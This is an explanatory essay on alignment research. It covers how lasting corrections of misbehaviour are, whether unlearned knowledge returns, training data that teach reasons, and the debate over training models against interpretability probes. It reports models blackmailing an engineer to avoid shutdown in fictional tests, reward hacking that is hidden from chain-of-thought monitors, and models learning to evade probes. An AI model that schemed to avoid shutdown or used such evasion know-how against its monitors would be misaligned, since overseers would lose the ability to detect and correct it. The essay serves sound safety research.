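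The table shows how often GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with 20 billion parameters, switched from a right answer to a wrong one suggested by a hint. The rate was 26.1 percent in the original model and 70.3 percent after it learned the habit.

| Correction | Immediately afterwards | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | After 2,000 examples of the habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
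| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

Ordinary training on unrelated material roughly doubled each rate, which should worry a company that keeps updating its assistant, but all three rates stayed well below the original model's. Retraining on the habit itself also had less effect than the calculation with u and v would suggest. Training on 2,000 examples had raised the original model's rate to 70.3 percent, but the same number raised the corrected models' rates to only about half that or less. If the training settings were comparable, correction had made the habit harder to learn. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, unrelated training hardly revived the habit after fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model regained less of the habit from the 2,000 examples than the model corrected with PEARL did.

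He and colleagues also corrected a GPT-OSS-20B model that training on insecure code had made broadly misaligned. Fine-tuning on general safety data cut misaligned answers from 29.5 to 3.8 percent, but further training on insecure code raised the rate to 7.2 percent after 2,000 examples and 14.8 percent after 18,000. With PEARL, the rate stayed below 2 percent throughout. GRPO's correction was less durable than PEARL's even with as many responses per prompt, so the harder starting points seem to matter. When a correction wears off quickly, the cause may therefore be the method more than the timing.

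The data used for the correction matter too. In OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), 35 steps of training on secure code were enough to realign a model by the main measure, but some other measures took much longer to recover. With health data instead, a feature for a "toxic persona" became less active but stayed above its original level. According to *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), realigning models that had become unsafe through direct preference optimisation sometimes made them less safe.

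Prevention needs the same durability tests. Preventative steering can remove a trait a model already has, but Grant and colleagues' gradient results suggest that later training without the vector could bring the trait back.

### Whether removed knowledge stays removed

The assistant might also have learned things it shouldn't from the customer conversations, such as people's addresses. Unlearning methods are meant to remove such facts from a finished model. To test these methods, researchers retrain the model on some of the removed facts and ask it about the others. If it answers correctly, the other facts must still have been in the weights in some form.

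Facts removed from a finished model often come back. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) removed facts from Llama 3.2 3B, then retrained it on 10 or 30 percent of them, and the model recovered much of the rest. Even retraining on harmless data brought facts back in most of the unlearned models. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports the same problem.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) evaluates the removal of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Llama 3.1 8B. After a modest amount of retraining, a model treated with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on the removed subjects, and one treated with a newer variant regained 30. Some other models regained little, but only because unlearning had ruined their overall performance. A model that lost less knowledge also has less to regain, so *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares methods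 at points where they have removed the same amount. The paper's own addition to an existing method still reduced relearning in that comparison.

At least one method has lasted much better. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) removed facts about five topics from a model, retrained it on two of them, and asked it 60 questions about the other three. The model answered 3 correctly after 200 steps of retraining, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. This is encouraging for removing addresses, which have little to do with one another. A subject such as biology is probably harder to remove, because related facts left in the model can help it reconstruct the missing ones.

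### Data that teach the reasons

If the company can find the flattering conversations, it can rewrite or remove them and then train as usual. It can also add data that teach the behaviour it wants. The best evidence for this approach comes from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional tests in which Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. They attribute this largely to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, so that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about how AIs behave.

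Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent, averaged over three tests. When the answers also discussed the ethics of the choice, misbehaviour fell to about 3 percent. With nearly three times as much data, it fell to about 1 percent.

A dataset in which users face ethical dilemmas and the assistant gives advice worked equally well with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, though it looked much less like the tests. The model trained on it also did best on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. The quality of the answers was crucial, and Claude had rewritten each one to fit its constitution. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 percent.

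Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In a related experiment, the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. But that reinforcement learning was also meant to make the model harmless, so it was an easier test of durability than the retraining in He's experiments.

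The equivalent for the company would be conversations in which the assistant explains why a customer is better off hearing about a mistake. This might work better than just deleting the compliments, although Kutasov and colleagues tested for blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, not for sycophancy.

Lindsey (2026), who also works at Anthropic, is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written in December, Lindsey says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov's results also include examples of this. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but the model still misbehaved in very different situations far more often than later models did. Such training also makes the tests less useful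 for finding the underlying problem.

The disagreement is mostly about how often good generalisation happens. Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets and measured the results to find data that generalised, and they say they don't fully understand why the best ones worked. If internal measurements could predict which data would generalise, those measurements would be useful even to a company that never edits a gradient. Well-chosen data may also be too weak when another part of training rewards the unwanted behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it.

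### Traces of a habit learned along with everything else

To check whether a correction removed the flattery or only hid it, the company might look inside the model. Researchers usually test tools for this on models that have learned an odd habit in a short, separate fine-tuning run. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) suspected in *The Model Organism Lottery* that training a habit in this way makes it unrealistically easy to find.

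Researchers trained 61 small models, each to have one of three harmless habits, such as preferring Italian food. They added the habit to some models after all other training. For others, they changed part of the preference data and repeated the original preference stage, so that the model learned the habit along with everything else. They adjusted the training so that versions with the same habit showed it about equally often, because otherwise a tool might find the habit more easily in one version just because it was stronger there.

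One of the tools was an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. It identified the habit 41.1 percent of the time on average across the trained models, but only 10.8 percent of the time when the habit had been part of the original preference stage. Steering gave a similar pattern. The pattern had exceptions, including the Italian food habit when tested with a tool that translates activations into likely words. Mixing unrelated text into a later fine-tuning run did not reliably make a habit harder to find, so it is a poor substitute for repeating the original stage.

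These models had only about a billion parameters, and the experiment changed only one stage of training. But sycophancy that comes from otherwise useful conversations is more like the habits learned in the original stage than the ones added later. A tool that easily finds planted flattery may therefore miss the company's problem. Concept ablation could miss it too, because it looks for unwanted directions by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. The company can still correct the assistant's answers without finding the habit inside the model, but it would have to rely on behavioural tests and further training to judge whether the habit was gone.

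## Does training on internals spoil them as a check?

Developers may want to inspect a finished model's internals for problems that its behaviour doesn't reveal. If they used the same inspection tools to train the model, finding nothing could mean that the problem is gone or only that the tools no longer detect it. Some AI safety researchers therefore want to keep these tools out of training.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the objection in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to go badly. "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability," he wrote. Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* (March 2025) turned this into a rule that developers may train on what a model produces, but never on what their tools reveal about how it got there.

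### The objection in steps

1. Developers have a detector that recognises many of a model's bad thoughts but misses some.
2. They penalise the model whenever the detector fires.
3. The model can avoid the penalty by having better thoughts or by having bad thoughts that the detector misses. Training rewards both.
4. The bad thoughts that remain are increasingly ones the detector misses, so its silence tells the developers less and less.

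Suppose a model cheats on half of its attempts, and a probe flags 90 percent of the cheating and 5 percent of the honest work. Out of 1,000 attempts, the probe flags 450 cheating attempts and 25 honest ones, and passes 50 cheating attempts and 475 honest ones. A penalty in reinforcement learning multiplies the probability of every flagged attempt by a factor below 1, then rescales all the probabilities so they add up to 1.

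| Factor for flagged attempts | Attempts that cheat | Cheating the probe catches | Attempts that cheat undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no penalty) | 50% | 90% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 17% | 47% | 8.7% |
| 0 | 9.5% | 0% | 9.5% |

The strictest penalty removes four fifths of the cheating, but makes the probe useless for finding the rest and nearly doubles the share of attempts that cheat undetected. The table understates the risk, because it assumes training only selects among things the model already does. Training might also change the activations so that the same cheating gets a lower probe score. In several experiments, including those in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* and *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), models learned to evade detectors during training.

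Yudkowsky worries that developers won't get unlimited retries with a very capable system. He doesn't claim that any difficulty on the list is impossible to solve in principle.

### Some methods wear out the check faster

*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, an essay in favour of training on internals, accepts Yudkowsky's point but notes that it doesn't establish how quickly the training removes misbehaviour or how quickly it damages the probe. A method that removes a lot of misbehaviour and does little damage to the probe might be worth using.

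The essay's author expects the most damage when the probe's score is part of the loss and gradients pass through the probe. Training then directly follows the gradient that lowers the score, and a small change in the activations may be easier to learn than a change in behaviour. Using the score only as a reward should do less damage. In the example above, 475 of the 525 unflagged attempts are honest, so rewarding unflagged attempts mostly strengthens honesty. The author concedes that this reasoning probably fails for a superintelligent model that works out how to subvert the probe.

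Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model should be safer still. Prasad and colleagues' hallucination probes kept working after this kind of training, and Thomas McGrath reports in Goodfire's essay that the approach continued to work over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a reward from a frozen copy also left the original probe's accuracy largely intact.

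A frozen copy is different from a frozen probe, which has fixed weights but reads the changing model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compared frozen probes with probes updated throughout fine-tuning. With frozen probes, the training loss could reach zero while the model still complied with harmful requests. With updated probes, the model became less harmful and more honest, and new probes fitted afterwards could still detect both properties.

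This result is the opposite of what Neel Nanda expected. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda argued that repeatedly retraining a probe is more worrying than using a fixed one, although it would probably make the method work better. A model trained against one fixed probe only has to defeat that probe, and researchers can probably fit another later, whereas a model trained against a long series of probes is under pressure to become hard to probe at all. The experiment is evidence against this, but it leaves open whether the result would hold under stronger optimisation, where Nanda's argument is strongest.

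Using a tool only for testing also selects for what the tool misses. One commenter on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* imagines a company that keeps training new models until one passes its test. If a model is misaligned and caught with probability p, and misaligned and missed with probability q, the model that finally passes is misaligned with probability

q / (1 − p)

With p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, that is 20 percent. By this standard, training on internals is worthwhile if it leaves less than a 20 percent chance of an undetected problem. But a company can repeat a large training run only a few times, whereas a penalty can act on every update, so a tool kept for testing should stay reliable much longer.

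### Byrnes's conditional defence

Steven Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about the usual way of training on internals, but thinks a different kind of system might avoid the problem. Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) uses human compassion as an example. People feel bad when they learn that a friend far away is suffering, so some part of the brain must turn a belief into a reward signal. This is a form of training on internals, yet people don't generally stop believing that their friends can suffer.

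Byrnes attributes this to the brain updating beliefs and desires differently. In a simplified version, a vector b represents what someone believes about a plan, and w·b is how much they want to do it. The reward depends on b but changes only w, so no update pushes b towards a form that the reward system would misread.

Byrnes later qualified this. Someone might already have two deceptive plans, only one of which would set off the alarm. This arrangement wouldn't create the other plan, but if the person happened to try it, the reward would make them repeat it. Byrnes also thinks human social instincts are less reliably kind in practice than in theory, and calls the approach worth studying but possibly unworkable.

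Language models don't have this separation, since the same gradient can update any of their weights. Developers might use gradient routing so that rewards based on internals update only the weights that hold a model's desires. But nobody knows whether such weights exist, or whether training could create them without making the model much worse.

A frozen copy is perhaps the closest thing available, since training cannot change its activations. However, those activations depend only on the text the copy is given. They may show that a claim about a court case is doubtful, but the copy has no access to whether another model wrote a misleading answer on purpose. Nanda mainly wants to train on internals because they might show whether a model did something for the right reasons or only because it detected that it was being watched. Using a frozen copy, the safest method in the ranking, loses much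 of that information.

### When the tools explain only part of the update

Under McGrath's gradient decomposition, developers would choose which labelled parts of an update to keep. The loss would include no penalty based on a detector, so it would not reward the model for producing a lower reading. Critics say this helps only if developers can interpret every part correctly, because otherwise the selection pressure shifts to the parts the tools do not explain.

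An update is the sum of its labelled parts plus a remainder r that the dictionary doesn't capture. If the developers remove the part labelled "pirate speech" while fitting the data still requires pirate speech, the error remains and continues to drive changes through the other parts and r, as it did through h2 in the toy model. The trait can then return in places the tools don't monitor, even though nothing rewarded the model for hiding it.

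The critics' argument is weaker if the model can fit the data without breaking the intervention. Nanda points out that gradient descent generally finds the easiest solution. An intervention has to be extremely robust if breaking it is the only way to do well on the data, but if there is also a harmless way, the intervention only has to be harder to get around than the harmless way is to learn. Concept ablation seems to have worked on insecure code for this reason, whereas a dataset in which every answer is evil offers no harmless alternative.

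### Some tools for training and others for testing

McGrath calls the conflict between training and testing "a real tension" and suggests using different tools for each. Training tools have to run constantly, so they must take little compute. McGrath would use sparse autoencoders and similar decompositions for this. An audit before release happens once and can use slower, more thorough methods, so McGrath would reserve activation oracles and AI agents with plenty of time to investigate the model for that stage.

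In the invented example, suppose a second probe catches 90 percent of all cheating, whether or not the first probe flags it. After the strictest penalty, it would still catch 90 percent of the remaining cheating, and about 1 percent of attempts would be cheating that neither probe catches. If the second probe misses exactly the same cases as the first, it would catch none of the remaining cheating. A second tool helps only to the extent that it catches cheating the first one misses.

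McGrath acknowledges this limit in a footnote, noting that the most successful tools so far rely on the same assumption about how models represent concepts, so a model that learned to violate it could escape all of them. McGrath is more optimistic about oracles and agents because they can detect more complicated patterns. But they may not be good enough yet, because the activation oracle in Szablewski and colleagues' experiments usually missed habits that models had learned during the original preference stage.

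A check can also fail when nobody trains on it. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes early experiments in which researchers penalised models for mentioning in their final answers that they had cheated in a certain way. The models then also left it out of their chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning they write before answering, even though the researchers didn't penalise it there. Testing tools could fail in the same way if they depend on representations that the training tools change.

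Researchers studying written reasoning already use separate monitors for training and evaluation. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) used one frozen judge to supply the reward and three other monitors to evaluate the result. The researchers used training reward to choose which checkpoint to evaluate, so the evaluation monitors did not influence that choice either.

*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes a stricter safeguard. Developers would save a copy of the model before any training on internals, evaluate that copy, and trust the later model no more than the saved one. They would also have to make the saved model as widely available as the later one. This would protect the check, but evaluating the saved model can't reveal problems that appear later. The essay warns particularly about repeated cycles, in which capability training produces new bad behaviours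 and the tools remove only the ones they can detect. Over many cycles, the surviving behaviours would be the hardest to detect.

### Research and premature adoption

Nanda thinks researchers should study these methods without assuming that companies should use them. All training optimises an imperfect measure of what developers want. By convention, developers may train on a model's behaviour but not on its written reasoning, and hardly anyone trains on internals. Nanda sees no fundamental reason to treat behaviour and internals differently, since the right rule depends on facts that nobody has established. For example, researchers don't know how much harder a probe is to defeat when no gradients pass through it, or whether training against a probe also damages activation oracles.

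Nanda also questions how much developers would lose by training on internals. He doesn't trust any existing lie detector, and he regards Anthropic's use of interpretability in its published model assessments as experimental, with no safety conclusion depending on it. He would worry little about using internals to stop a model from filling its code with unnecessary error handling, but more about using them against reward hacking, because that might damage tools for detecting deception in general.

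One commenter replies that developers need a detector that training hasn't touched. If they train only on behaviour, they can still check the reasoning that led to it and the underlying activations, but if they train on the activations too, there is no deeper level to check.

The same commenter expects companies to adopt any useful method unless someone has already shown that it hides problems, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. According to the commenter, Anthropic at first trained on written reasoning, and OpenAI had to publish a paper to argue that this leads models to hide what they are doing. Nanda answers that outsiders could easily test a method for this effect, but that persuading companies to care would be harder because nobody has yet shown that internals are as useful a check as written reasoning.

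Nanda also thought adoption was some way off, because changing the software that trains leading models would be "a massive pain". Others disagreed, and one thought the change would take at most a few days. Nanda conceded that using a probe's score as a reward would be easier than passing gradients through the probe. He added that a reward model with a linear output is essentially a probe on the last layer. Companies have used such reward models for years with no obvious harm to interpretability, although they were not designed to detect deception.

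In *themanxloiner's shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, McGrath made a firmer commitment to endorse such methods in a risky setting, such as training a leading model, only with "a strong solution to the train/test issue". A critic asked why Goodfire didn't rule out leading AI companies as customers. McGrath thought they were unlikely customers because they are few and could easily develop the methods themselves. But McGrath would not rule them out, because Goodfire might want to sell them monitoring tools and because a method that passed every test would be worthless if nobody used it where it mattered.

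The critic expected the usual route to be a partnership followed by an acquisition. Within months, OpenAI was discussing an acquisition with Goodfire, and by November the two had agreed on the embedded assessments. Monitoring and debugging training runs is compatible with McGrath's condition, but it puts Goodfire's tools close to the runs the condition was meant to protect. The condition also doesn't define what counts as a strong solution.

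### Google's accidental penalty

The best recent evidence from a leading company concerns written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, as measured by the frequency of words associated with hacking, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

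If those features track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks by the end for every 100 at the start. About 11 of the original 100 were silent, compared with 46 of the 126. Hacks mentioned in the reasoning fell only from 89 to 80, so most of the drop in hacking words must have come from the model saying less about the hacks it did mention. A developer who counted those words would have seen an apparent large improvement even though hacking had increased.

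In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline.

Like Google, Anthropic has accidentally trained against its models' written reasoning, and it has done so more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that such accidents can make deliberate misbehaviour look like an honest error. Later models that learn from the affected reasoning could inherit the problem. Redwood notes that Anthropic did not rely much on written reasoning in its risk report and so had not made protecting it a top priority. A rule against training on internals could fail in the same way if nobody checks that the company follows it.

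The Google result applies to activations only by analogy. A model can stop mentioning a shortcut in its written reasoning while still taking it. Activations, however, carry out the computation itself, so if the model has to recognise a hidden test to exploit it, that information must be somewhere in its activations, though perhaps in a form the probe can't read. Developers can also fit a new probe to the activations, but a new reader of the written reasoning can't recover what the model left out.

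In another respect, activations may be a more fragile check than the model's written reasoning. Anyone can read the reasoning and notice that it has become vague or oddly short. A probe reduces thousands of activation values to one score, which looks the same whether the model has become honest or the probe has stopped working.

*Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* proposes a distinction that may apply to both. Its framework predicts that a reward will damage written reasoning if the reward conflicts with what the model needs to write to do the task, but not if it agrees with the task or has no bearing on it. In one experiment, a penalty on long reasoning forced a model that had to track coin flips into abbreviations that the researchers could no longer interpret with confidence. Google's penalty looks like a conflict, because the hacking increased even as the penalty discouraged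 the model from writing about it. For activations, the corresponding advice would be to remove the reward for cheating before penalising the thought of it, which is close to McGrath's advice not to fight backprop.

### What a fair test would measure

To find out whether a method spoils internals as a check, researchers would need to measure the behaviour, the probe used in training and an independent probe, before and after training. They would need all three because what a change in one means depends on what happens to the other two.

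| Behaviour | Training probe afterwards | Independent probe afterwards | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Works | Works | The method helped and the check survived |
| Better | Fails | Works | The method used up one probe, but an audit is still possible |
| Unchanged | Fails | Works | The model evaded the training probe only |
| Unchanged | Fails | Fails | The problem remains and both tools miss it |

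Researchers need to measure the behaviour without relying on any probe. For reward hacking, they could use tasks with planted loopholes and have a program record whether the model used one. A probe works if it separates labelled good and bad cases, however often it fires. Cheating may be rare after training, so researchers would have to provoke more of it. Otherwise, there would be too few cases for the accuracy figures to mean anything.

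The independent probe should be built from different data and, ideally, use a different kind of tool. The researchers should choose it before the run and keep it out of training decisions, such as selecting a checkpoint or adjusting a penalty. Otherwise, it would become part of the training.

They would also need a comparison run on the same data that doesn't use internals, because ordinary training also makes probes less accurate, as Ravulapalli and Chadha found. If the independent probe's AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.80 with the method and from 0.92 to 0.85 without it, the method would account for only 0.05 of the 0.12 drop.

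When a probe fails, training a new one shows whether the information is still there. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* tests the original probe, then a new linear probe, then a small network that can read more complicated patterns. In one experiment, the original probe's AUROC for harmful answers fell from 0.87 to about 0.6, while new linear probes still reached 0.84 to 0.86. The model would have seemed nearly impossible to monitor if only the original probe had been tested.

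But refitting requires labelled examples, and someone auditing a real model may not know what to label. A more realistic test would give auditors the trained models without telling them what is wrong. *AuditBench* (2026) provides models with hidden behaviours for this purpose. It found that the method used to train a behaviour into a model can make the behaviour systematically easier or harder to find, so it used several methods. A test of training on internals should also use several training methods, and repeat its measurements after longer runs, since BLOCK-EM's protection against misalignment wore off only with prolonged training.
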